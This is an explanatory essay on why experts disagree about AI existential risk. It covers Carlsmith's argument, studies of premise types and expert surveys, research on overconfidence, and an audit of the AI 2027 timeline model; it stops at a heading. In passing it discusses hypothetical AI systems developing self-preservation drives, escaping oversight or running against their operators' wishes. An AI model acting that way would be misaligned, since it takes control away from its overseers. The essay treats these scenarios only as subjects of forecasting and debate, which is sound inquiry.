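A commenter on the forum warned that listing many routes to an outcome can mislead people, who may find each one "not-too-improbable" and conclude that the outcome must be highly likely. Someone who gives 10% to an AI catastrophe when asked directly might give 5% to each of five mutually exclusive scenarios, which adds up to 25%. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. The comment doesn't show how strong the effect is for AI risk.

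Carlsmith's main reply is that a short argument can also mislead. Someone who estimates the risk in one step may not notice that several separate things have to happen. The same commenter added that good forecasters often break questions into steps, because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

Carlsmith also predicted that his critics would disagree with his numbers more than with his method, and the reviews mostly support this. Nine reviewers gave a probability for all six premises, and eight of them gave an overall estimate close to the product of their own numbers, though some may have simply multiplied to get it. The exception is Kokotajlo, who gave 65% although his numbers multiply to 44%. He and Soares were the only two reviewers who raised the multiple-stage fallacy. In Kokotajlo's case, the structure of the argument accounts for a factor of 1.5, which is small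 compared with the spread among the reviewers.

Two people who use decomposition can check for mistakes by estimating the risk in more than one way. They can first give a single overall number, then work through the premises, and then estimate the chance that everything needed for humanity to survive goes right. If the three results differ, at least one contains a mistake, and finding it is more useful than averaging the results.

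### What kinds of premises divide people in public debate

Carlsmith's reviewers were all responding to his argument. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) instead studied people who made their own arguments as guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews that often deal with AI. They used language models to analyse episodes 1 to 493, from April 2018 to March 2026, except two they couldn't obtain. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, 209 of them about existential risk, along with the premises behind each conclusion.

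The researchers distinguish five types of premise, and most of the examples here come from the interviews with LeCun and Yampolskiy:

- A **factual** premise says what is or was the case, such as that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.
- A **forecast** says what will happen, such as that AI systems will eventually modify themselves.
- A **causal** premise says what leads to what, such as that a personal AI assistant would block other systems' attempts to manipulate its user.
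- An **evaluative** premise says what is good or bad, such as that human extinction is unacceptable.
- A **definitional** premise says what a term covers, such as what counts as controlling an AI system.

For existential risk, Koçak and colleagues paired each of 87 optimistic conclusions with each of 106 pessimistic ones and removed the 40 pairs in which both came from the same speaker. The models classified 7,526 of the remaining 9,182 pairs (82%) as conclusions that one person couldn't consistently hold together. They then looked for the premises that clashed, and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers resolved a root disagreement.

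A type of premise that comes up often will naturally cause more disagreements than a rare one. The researchers therefore compared each type's share of the root disagreements with its share of all the premises in the paired arguments, which they call the base rate:

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Base rate | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | +11.5 (6.4 to 16.9) |
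| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | +15.0 (11.1 to 19.0) |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% | −19.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% | −5.4 (−7.9 to −2.7) |

Definitions make up the remaining 4% or so. Speakers on both sides state many facts, but they disagree mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about those facts.

LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do now. The models found three root disagreements between the two men. The first is about a forecast, and concerns whether AI systems will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is causal, and concerns whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. The third is factual, and concerns whether the historical pattern of people finding a countermeasure to each new technology applies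 to a disaster that leaves no second chance. Four other disagreements would disappear if they agreed on how gradual progress will be.

The models tried to fill in premises that speakers left unstated, including values, and 42.5% of the evaluative premises they recorded were only implied. In the debate about AI companions, evaluative premises made up a larger share of disagreements than their base rate would predict, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. So the method can at least pick up disputes about values. The result also fits the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose participants differed mainly over forecasts and causes. Values can still matter between two particular people, as they may have for Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith, who gave 50% and 95% to the premise that losing power to AI systems would be a catastrophe.

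Koçak and colleagues also grouped each side's arguments by the mechanism they rely on, and they summarise the dispute over extinction as "design versus emergence". Optimists tend to see AI as an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate and control. In six of their arguments, AI lacks the drives that would lead it to harm people because engineers design it, whereas animals got their drives from evolution. Pessimists tend to see AI as a process whose abilities and failures nobody can fully foresee. Their most common mechanism, in 14 arguments by 12 speakers, is a superintelligence whose goals have no place for humans. But the optimists' most common mechanism, in ten arguments by ten speakers, concerns timelines, because they see no credible path to superintelligence any time soon.

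The percentages may not hold for AI researchers in general, because they describe podcast guests, whom a host chose partly for being interesting to talk to. The large number of pairs also makes the study look bigger than it is, since all the pairs are drawn from the same 193 conclusions. Koçak and colleagues allow for this in their intervals, but they don't allow for differences in when the guests spoke. Some pairs compare a guest from 2018 with one from 2026, and such guests may differ because they were looking at different AI systems.

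Language models did most of the analysis, and people checked only part of it. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments from 30 interviews. They accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing invented. In an earlier round, before the researchers improved the procedure, at least one student had been only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. The students compared the arguments with summaries written by language models, so their approval doesn't show that the summaries were faithful to the interviews. It also doesn't show that the models sorted the disagreements correctly, and the percentages depend on that sorting. Causal premises and forecasts can be hard to tell apart, so I trust the combined share of the two categories, about two thirds of root disagreements, more than the share of either one.

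### Tools or agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) points to a similar divide. It surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning on how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Their answers formed two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tended to say that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe.

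Field also compared professions. These are average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
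| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The professions differ least on self-preservation drives, which many people consider the main point of dispute. They differ much more on whether people could switch off a dangerous system and on how soon such systems might exist. This suggests looking first at Carlsmith's premises about disempowerment and timelines.

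Safety researchers made up only 9.3% of the sample, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey. Their average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, so it seems that only seven of them rated the statements. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. People who already had strong views on AI safety may have been more willing to reply.

The survey also measured how well people knew the ideas behind the worry. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, as had 70% of academics. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The difference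 was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn an AI system off, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. It may, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read it. His experiment gives the suggestion little support. He randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and found no significant difference in how their views changed. But the reading took less than five minutes, and with only 87 people continuing past it, about 22 per text, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

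### Causes of disagreement that are not premises

People may also differ in how much they trust a long theoretical argument. In the discussion of Carlsmith's draft, one commenter objected that a 5% estimate of catastrophe means being 95% confident that there won't be one, and asked what the world would look like if the danger were real. Another replied that the two outcomes aren't symmetrical, because most events as specific as AI systems taking power from humanity never happen, and the only reason to consider this one is an argument that makes it plausible. On this view, the estimate should depend on how likely the argument is to be right.

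Both sides have examples. According to a quotation in the discussion, the physicist Enrico Fermi gave only a 10% chance that uranium fission emits neutrons, which would make a chain reaction possible. Nothing in the physics of the time justified so low a number, and chain reactions turned out to be possible. In Carlsmith's example, a man called Bob has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions, so we should doubt his next one even if it turns out to be right. The examples don't settle whether the case for AI risk is more like the case for a chain reaction or one of Bob's predictions.

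It is unclear how much of the gap this difference in trust explains, because neither Koçak and colleagues nor Field measured it. Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists use a similar mix of premise types when they discuss the same topic, which is some evidence against the idea that one side argues from facts and the other from speculation. Pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises, an average of 5.85 versus 5.47 for optimistic ones. The researchers suggest pessimists may have felt they had to argue their case more fully, but this is a guess.

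**Self-selection** is another likely cause. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying it, so safety researchers would be more worried than others even if their work taught them nothing. Field's figures show that they are more worried, but a single survey can't show whether they were worried before they started. A participant in the forum discussion put safety researchers' typical estimate at about 30%, compared with about 3% for Carlsmith and several other published sources.

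Even if selection explains the difference, it isn't obvious which way to correct for it. Suppose everyone's estimate is the true risk plus random error. The people who join the field will be those whose error was on the high side, and an outsider should adjust the field's estimates downward. Suppose instead that some people are better at noticing danger early. They will join first, and their higher estimates will be more accurate than everyone else's. A commenter on Carlsmith's post described both possibilities, and the survey figures fit either.

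The evidence on **incentives** is weaker still. One commenter claimed that people in the effective altruism movement often quote a risk of 1% to 10% because a higher number would make them look like cranks. He gave examples of cautious public statements, but these don't show what the speakers privately believed. He also acknowledged that it was rude to open a conversation by speculating about motives. Incentives could also push estimates up, since a safety researcher's job depends on other people taking the danger seriously. Someone at an AI company may have a financial reason to play the danger down.

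**Social circles** probably matter too. Carlsmith writes that he talks about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues who are "heavily selected for being concerned" about it, and he expects this to distort his judgement in ways he can't easily correct. This is one person's account of himself, and he couldn't say how large the effect was. Researchers could test for it by recording people's estimates of the risk, and those of their closest colleagues, before they enter the field and again several years later. If newcomers are already worried when they arrive, selection explains much of the gap. If their estimates rise only after they join, they have either learned something or absorbed the views around them. Asking for their reasons for each premise would help to show which.

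## Recognising overconfidence in one's own model

People who build a model of AI risk know the reasons for it and remember the objections they have answered. They know far less about why other people reject it, and they can't account for considerations that never occurred to them. Someone who adopts the most convincing of several arguments will also tend to pick one that looks better than it is, because mistakes in an argument's favour make it more likely to be chosen. Even careful and honest people can therefore overrate their own models.

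### Three errors with one name

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that psychologists had long called "overconfidence". The first is overestimation, as when a researcher believes that 80% of her past forecasts about AI came true, but only 60% did. The second is overplacement, as when she wrongly thinks her record is better than her critics'. The third is overprecision, which means being surer that one's belief is accurate than the evidence warrants, as when she is 90% sure that AGI will arrive between 2029 and 2033 but her evidence supports only 50%.

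These errors don't always occur together. In Moore and Healy's experiment, 82 students each took 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions. On the hard quizzes they answered 0.7 questions correctly on average and thought they had answered 1.5, yet they underestimated their scores relative to another participant's by about 1.4 points. On the easy quizzes they slightly underestimated their own scores but overestimated their relative scores by half a point. Moore and Healy's explanation is that after a quiz, people have a rough idea of how they did and a much rougher one of how others did, so they guess that others scored close to what they had expected before the quiz. When the quiz turns out to be very hard, that guess is too high.

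Overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. Students gave ranges that they were about 90% sure would contain a score, but the ranges contained the true score only 73% of the time. For predictions they made before the quiz, when they knew least, the figure was 55%. The students learned the results after every round but were still too sure in the last rounds.

Estimating the risk from AI is very hard, and researchers get no feedback on how accurate their estimates are. If the quiz results carry over, a researcher who finds the question hard may underrate her model relative to other people's and still be too sure of its estimate. Overprecision can also occur with either low or high estimates. LeCun, whose estimate is very low, and Yampolskiy, whose estimate is very high, make equally bold claims, and at least one of them must be far surer than the evidence warrants.

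### Why the gaps are hard to see from inside

People think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*. In the first of their twelve studies, 16 Yale graduate students rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood devices such as zippers, cylinder locks and helicopters. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these work and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after a probing question exposed gaps in their explanations.

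The illusion of explanatory depth mostly affects people's knowledge of mechanisms. Mills and Keil (2004) point out in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* that adults judge their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately. A model of AI risk is mainly a claim about mechanisms, so people are likely to overestimate how well they understand their own. "AI systems will seek power because power helps with any goal" feels like a complete explanation, and so does "companies will fix dangerous behaviour as they discover it". Both leave out who does what, in what order, and what happens if one step fails.

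The finding that people rate their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it has held up well. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports three preregistered experiments in which explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings for unrelated things. For example, participants who had tried to explain a zipper thought they knew less about how snow forms. So a lower rating may reflect a general loss of confidence, and the person may still not have found the specific gap in their understanding.

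How badly the illusion affects specialists is less clear. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes lay understanding as coarse and full of gaps, and says that scientists may not be so different. He argues that science works largely because scientists learn to use what other people understand. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) also argues that such illusions are a serious possibility in science, but it extrapolates from experiments on ordinary people and doesn't measure the illusion in scientists.

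A second obstacle is the bias blind spot, people's tendency to see bias in others more readily than in themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming circumstances for failure. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 and the average American's at 6.75. Another 30 students rated themselves at 5.05 and their classmates at 5.85. The proposed explanation is that people check themselves for bias by introspection, which doesn't reveal most biases, and assume that anyone who disagrees with what seems obvious to them must be biased. In arguments about AI risk, each side can attribute the other's views to incentives. Such explanations may be true, but they come to mind much more easily about an opponent than about oneself.

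Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated two of the studies with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. The average difference between ratings of self and others was 1.00 standard deviations, compared with 0.86 in the original. The Stanford students in the original had seemed to rate themselves no better than others on faults that people notice in themselves, such as procrastination, but participants in the larger samples favoured themselves there too, though less strongly. In the largest sample, 621 people rated their own personalities and then read that most people rate themselves too favourably. Even so, 82% said their own ratings were accurate or too modest.

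Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found the same gap among 1,057 people but doubt that a failure of self-knowledge explains all of it. The experimenter tells participants that people in general have the bias, so those who rate others as biased may simply be accepting what they were told. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated the average respondent above the middle of the scale, and about 50% rated themselves above it. This objection suggests that the experiments exaggerate the blind spot, but it doesn't show that people can see their own biases. Intelligence may not help, since one earlier study found larger blind spots in people with better reasoning skills and another found no clear relationship.

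People also give too little weight to what others think, which Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called egocentric discounting. In a later experiment, Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, showed them another student's guess for each and let them revise. The weight of the advice is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

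A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it. The advisers were on average slightly more accurate than the students they advised, but the students gave their advice a weight of only 0.27. The best weight, calculated from the true dates, would have averaged 0.44. In later experiments of the same kind, with 17,296 people in 129 samples, the average weight was 0.39. That estimate may be somewhat too high, because studies that found lower weights seem to have gone unpublished.

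Even this limited use of advice reduced the students' average error from 56 years to 45. Raising every weight by 0.17 would have improved accuracy by only a few per cent more. Whether people consider a second opinion seems to matter much more than exactly how they weight it.

Yaniv thinks people discount advice because they can recall the evidence for their own answer but not the evidence behind the adviser's. His finding that better-informed students discounted advice more fits this explanation. In his second experiment, with 48 people, the better-informed half gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own answer and 0.17 to advice far from it. People move least when they are well informed and the advice is far from their own answer, as when a specialist on AI risk meets an estimate a hundred times her own. Hearing from more opponents may not help much because, according to Yaniv (2012),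 people give about the same total weight to other opinions whether there are two, four or eight.

### Tetlock's political experts

These experiments used short questions and mostly students. The best-known evidence about experts who rely on large theories is in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which reports about 20 years of political forecasting. The 284 participants commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They gave more than 80,000 probabilities, mostly by dividing 100% among three outcomes, such as more, less or about the same of something. On average they did hardly better than someone who gave each outcome one third, and simple rules that extended recent trends beat them. Events they had called impossible or nearly so happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they had called certain did not happen.

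Experience and political leaning made little difference to accuracy, but style of thinking did. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place the experts on a scale between what the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory and dislike unresolved questions, and foxes, who draw on many smaller ideas and accept contradictions between them. The hedgehogs gave more extreme probabilities and forecast less accurately, and they did worst on long-range questions in their own specialities. Tetlock thinks their knowledge hurt them there because it gave them more ways to defend their theory.

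The economist Bryan Caplan objected in *Have the Experts Been Weighed, Measured, and Found Wanting?* (2007) that Tetlock had asked only questions on which informed people disagree, leaving out what experts reliably know. This weakens the claim that experts predict little better than chance, but it does not explain why foxes beat hedgehogs on the same questions.

Defenders of hedgehogs say that bold forecasters are wrong more often but better at predicting rare, important changes. Tetlock tested this by rescoring the forecasts to penalise missed changes more heavily than false alarms. The hedgehogs' disadvantage narrowed but did not disappear. This doesn't fully refute the defence, because his 20-year sample contains few great upheavals, and a theory that is right about one of them might outweigh many small errors.

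The study also shows only a correlation. Nobody randomly assigned the experts a style of thinking, so a hedgehog who started quoting several theories wouldn't necessarily become more accurate.

The result doesn't favour either side of the AI risk debate. Someone can be a hedgehog about the claim that a superintelligence with the wrong goals will kill everyone, or about the claim that AI is a normal technology and will spread like earlier ones, so a high or low estimate doesn't show how a person reached it. And if AI does break with past patterns, a fox who relies on base rates could have an excellent record until the break and then be badly wrong.

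### How far this applies to AI risk researchers

There are very few direct measurements of AI risk researchers' calibration, and apparently none of their calibration about catastrophes. Some researchers have made short-term forecasts of AI progress that have since resolved, but most published risk estimates come without any record of the person's other forecasts. The claim that the field is overconfident therefore rests mainly on analogy.

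Tetlock's experts are a fairly good analogy for AI risk researchers, who wait years to learn whether their forecasts were right, as those experts often did. Weather forecasters are well calibrated, but they get an answer the next day. Overconfidence also occurs in fields with far better data. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared old measurements of quantities such as the speed of light with later, better values, and found that physicists had often stated margins of error that were too small. The AI Impacts surveys offer indirect evidence of overconfidence about AI. Changing only the format of the question moved researchers' dates for high-level machine intelligence by many years, so anyone who was sure of a narrow range was probably too sure.

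Many people in AI safety have read about overconfidence. This may help them choose better methods, but knowledge alone doesn't seem to be enough to protect them from being overconfident. One of Chandrashekar and colleagues' samples consisted of 45 Hong Kong students who already knew the research on biases, and they still rated themselves as less biased than other students.

Some researchers may have the opposite problem and rely on other people too much. The quiz experiment is one reason to expect this, since people who face a hard task tend to assume that others are doing better. Yaniv's data are another reason. In his first experiment, participants gave the adviser's guess a weight of about 0.7 or more in 22% of individual answers. The less well-informed half of his second group gave advice an average weight of about one half, however far it was from their own answer. A newcomer to AI safety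 who adopts a senior colleague's estimate would fit this pattern.

Adopting another researcher's estimate may be reasonable for a newcomer, but it misleads everybody else. Suppose ten researchers say that the risk is about 10%, and seven of them took the number from one of the other three. An outsider might count ten independent judgements when there are only three. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students estimate facts about Switzerland several times. When the students could see one another's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group did not become more accurate.

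A researcher can also make both mistakes at once, by taking a date for AGI from a respected colleague and then being far too sure of the argument she builds on it. To check for this, she can mark which of the probabilities in her premises she worked out herself and which she borrowed. She can then publish her own model's estimate beside her overall belief, so that readers don't count a borrowed opinion twice.

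### Correctives, in the order to use them

A good way to start is to write down events that the model implies are very improbable before a stated date. Someone who sees AI as a controllable tool might write that no AI system will keep running for a week against its operator's wishes before the end of 2028. Someone who expects misaligned AI systems might write that, by then, no highly capable system will have been allowed to run its own training for a year without seriously trying to escape oversight. If a model rules out nothing before the catastrophe itself, its maker has no way to notice a mistake in time.

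People need a written record of their forecasts because memory changes. In *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975), Fischhoff and Beyth asked students for the probabilities of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the outcomes they believed had happened. When events went against the experts Tetlock studied, many said that they had been almost right or merely early, and they changed their minds much less than their own earlier statements required. A dated list makes it harder to misremember a forecast or explain away a failed one, but there is little evidence that keeping one improves a person's calibration by itself.

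Someone checking their own model should then explain its mechanism step by step, as Rozenblit and Keil's students did. Someone who thinks an AI system could escape human control should write out what the system does first, what it needs to do that, who could notice, and why they fail to stop it. Someone who thinks people will keep control should write out who detects the problem, how quickly, and what gives them the power and the motive to act.

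Explaining how something works reliably lowers people's sense of how well they understand it, but it may not change what they think. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach and colleagues (2013) found that people took more moderate positions on a policy, such as a carbon trading scheme, after explaining how it would work. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports three preregistered attempts to replicate this, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. Participants again felt that they understood less, but their positions stayed just as extreme. Listing reasons why one is right tends to strengthen a belief, so a researcher who sets out to explain her model but ends up defending it may become more confident.

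**Arguing the opposite case** has better support. In Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), people answered general-knowledge questions and said how sure they were. Writing down a reason why their answer might be wrong brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, while writing down a reason in its favour made no difference. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies on it with mixed results. Participants still favoured studies that agreed with them when told to be fair and unbiased, but not when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its result had been the reverse.

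Two or three strong objections are better than a long list. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker reported in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002) that people who had to think of ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the real outcome had been foreseeable. They found the task hard, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives.

With the objections in mind, the researcher can **make a second estimate and average it with the first**. In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) asked 428 people factual questions twice and found that averaging a person's two guesses was more accurate than using either one. Guessing again immediately gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, and waiting three weeks gave about a third. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) reported that people gained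 more if they considered beforehand why their first answer might be wrong. But White and Antonakis (2013) reanalysed the data and found equal gains with and without that step. So there is better evidence for waiting before the second estimate than for looking for errors in the first, and asking another person helps more than either.

The method of averaging matters when probabilities are small. If a researcher's two estimates of the same probability are 1% and 20%, the ordinary average is 10.5%, but averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 4.8%. She should choose the method before she sees the second estimate, or she may pick whichever result she prefers.

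She is only then ready to **state an opponent's view to the opponent's satisfaction**. In Caplan's strict version, the ideological Turing test, a person passes if readers can't distinguish her statement of a view from one by someone who holds it. The opponent has to be the judge, because a person who can't see her own bias can't tell whether her summary is fair. A sceptic might learn this way that the worried researcher doesn't expect AI systems to hate people, and the researcher might learn that the sceptic does expect serious accidents. The exercise prevents people from refuting a view that nobody holds, but there seems to be no good experiment on whether it makes their forecasts more accurate.

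The slowest corrective is to **practise on questions that resolve soon**. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people detailed feedback after sets of 200 questions. Those who were badly calibrated improved a great deal, almost entirely after the first set, but the skill carried over only partly to other kinds of task. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang and colleagues report that forecasters of world events who had less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning were 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained forecasters in each of four yearly tournaments. The training was assigned at random, so it probably caused the difference. In Moore and Healy's experiment, by contrast, 18 rounds of feedback didn't stop students from misjudging their scores. This may be because they were told their score each time but not how often they had been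 right when they were 90% sure.

### Eleven hits in twenty

Suppose a researcher called Dana has recorded 20 forecasts about AI, such as the date of a product release or the score on a test. For each, she gave a range she was 90% sure would contain the answer, but only 11 of the ranges did. If her true hit rate were 90% and the forecasts were independent, she would do this badly only about once in 17,000 times, so bad luck is a poor explanation. Her record nearly matches that of Moore and Healy's students before they saw the quiz.

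To work out how likely her next range is to contain the answer, she can count her earlier opinion of her own calibration as if it were a number of past cases:

expected hit rate = (prior hits + observed hits) / (prior cases + observed cases)

If she began with almost no opinion, counted as one hit in two cases, her estimated hit rate is 12/22, or about 55%. Her true rate could still be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. If she had good earlier evidence of being well calibrated, counted as 18 hits in 20 cases, the estimate is 29/40, or about 73%. Either way, she shouldn't call her next range a 90% range.

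She can also widen the range. If her errors follow a bell curve, a true 90% range has to be about 2.2 times as wide as one that contains the answer 55% of the time. A forecast of 18 to 30 months then becomes 11 to 37 months. With the 73% hit rate, the factor is about 1.5, which gives 15 to 33 months. Before doing this, Dana should look at her nine misses. If progress was faster than she expected in all of them, she needs to move her ranges as well as widen them. If one surprise caused most of the misses, her 20 forecasts give her less evidence than 20 independent cases would.

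Her record is less useful for correcting her estimate that AI has a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. A single probability has no range to widen, so correcting it for overprecision means moving it closer to some starting point, and her record doesn't determine which one. Suppose she divides the distance in log odds between her estimate and the starting point by the same factor of 2.2. If she starts from 50%, as someone who thinks nobody knows anything might, her 5% becomes 21%. If she starts from a base rate of 0.1%, it becomes 0.6%. The same 11 hits can therefore justify quadrupling her estimate or dividing it by eight, depending on the starting point, which is what sceptics and worried researchers disagree about.

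Dana's past questions were also similar to one another and very different from the question of whether humanity will end. They were about products and tests, and she got answers within months. She may be worse at judging an unprecedented event, or better because she has thought about it for years, and she can't tell which from 20 short-term forecasts. She also can't use them to work out how likely it is that her whole model is wrong. She does have good reason to distrust any argument of her own that depends on the risk being 5% rather than 1% or 20%.

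## Auditing a quantitative model

A researcher's record of short-term forecasts can show that she is overconfident, but not where her model goes wrong. If the model consists of numbers and code, other people can look for the mistake directly. An auditor should reproduce the published result, vary each input, try a different model structure, compare the model with data its builders didn't use, and look for results that hardly depend on the inputs. Finally, the auditor should allow for errors in the model that nobody has noticed.

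The timeline model behind "AI 2027" is a good case to learn from because its builders published their code and responded in detail to a thorough critique. "AI 2027" is a scenario released in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI systems become superintelligent in 2027, and whether they then kill everyone depends on what governments do. The model forecasts only when AI systems will be able to do the programming that AI research requires, so it bears on the risk in the same way as Carlsmith's premise about timelines.

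### How the model works

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch, 2025) predicts when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do. The definition also requires that the company be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 copies for each of its research engineers, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

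The simpler of their two methods extends a trend in time horizons found by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In early 2025 the forecasters put the current horizon at 15 minutes. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years on METR's tasks, while Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Both used 4.5 months as their central estimate of the horizon's doubling time.

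The result also depends on the shape of the curve. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 10% to slower growth. The other 45% went to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. One of his reasons was that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one day to two. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, then n doublings take:

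t = T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years (20,000 hours) takes about 16.3 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that is 73 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before (a = 10%), it is 37 months.

The forecasters then add a few months for making the system cheap and fast, subtract about one because companies have better systems than they release, and speed everything up to reflect the help that AI systems give researchers. They run the calculation thousands of times, drawing most inputs at random from ranges they consider plausible.

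The second method, which Lifland trusts more, starts from the date when AI systems will match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the months needed to close seven further gaps, such as coping with large codebases and working without feedback.

With Lifland's inputs, the median date was August 2027 by the first method and December 2028 by the second. His overall median was 2030. The most likely year was earlier, 2026 by the first method and 2027 by the second, because the distributions have a long tail of late dates. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026), he said the team had tried to show what it thought most likely, but that one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode. Anyone who mistook the story's date for the forecasters' median would have expected the superhuman coder too soon.

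### Reproducing the result

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long review of the code. Titotal points out that the description of the second method shows a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the code contains no such curve. Instead, each forecaster typed in a range of dates. The fitted curve put the date of the top score between early 2026 and early 2027, while Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

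A graph on the "AI 2027" website didn't come from the model. Its caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, although the model uses 10%. The code also seemed to start the simulation on the day someone runs it, so running it again a week later might give a different answer.

The forecasters replied in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They agreed that the graph should have come from the model, and had since found a mistake in its code. But they said the graph had understated their case, because it showed faster progress in 2025 than the model did and so made new results look less impressive. On RE-Bench, they conceded only that the write-up was unclear, since it did list each forecaster's range, which titotal had at first overlooked and apologised for missing. Even so, a reader who saw the fitted curve would naturally have thought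 the date came from data. An auditor should therefore check the code as well as the description.

### Varying the inputs

Varying one input at a time shows which guesses the answer depends on. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* reports that forecasters at FutureSearch ran the second method with their own inputs and got a median of 2032, while Lifland's inputs gave 2028 and Jurkovic's gave 2027. These medians were up to five years apart, although all three sets of inputs came from people who accepted the same structure. When titotal took the help from AI systems out of Lifland's version of the second method, the median was four years later.

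The fraction a deserved more attention than it got. The forecasters drew other inputs from ranges but fixed this one at 10%. In the formula above, changing it to 5% lengthens the wait for Lifland's threshold from 37 months to 51, and changing it to 20% shortens the wait to 22. When Lifland gave it a range in a revision dated May 2025, the median moved by only about a month, because values above and below 10% partly cancel out. An auditor who looks only at the median can therefore miss an input that matters a great deal.

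### Replacing the structure

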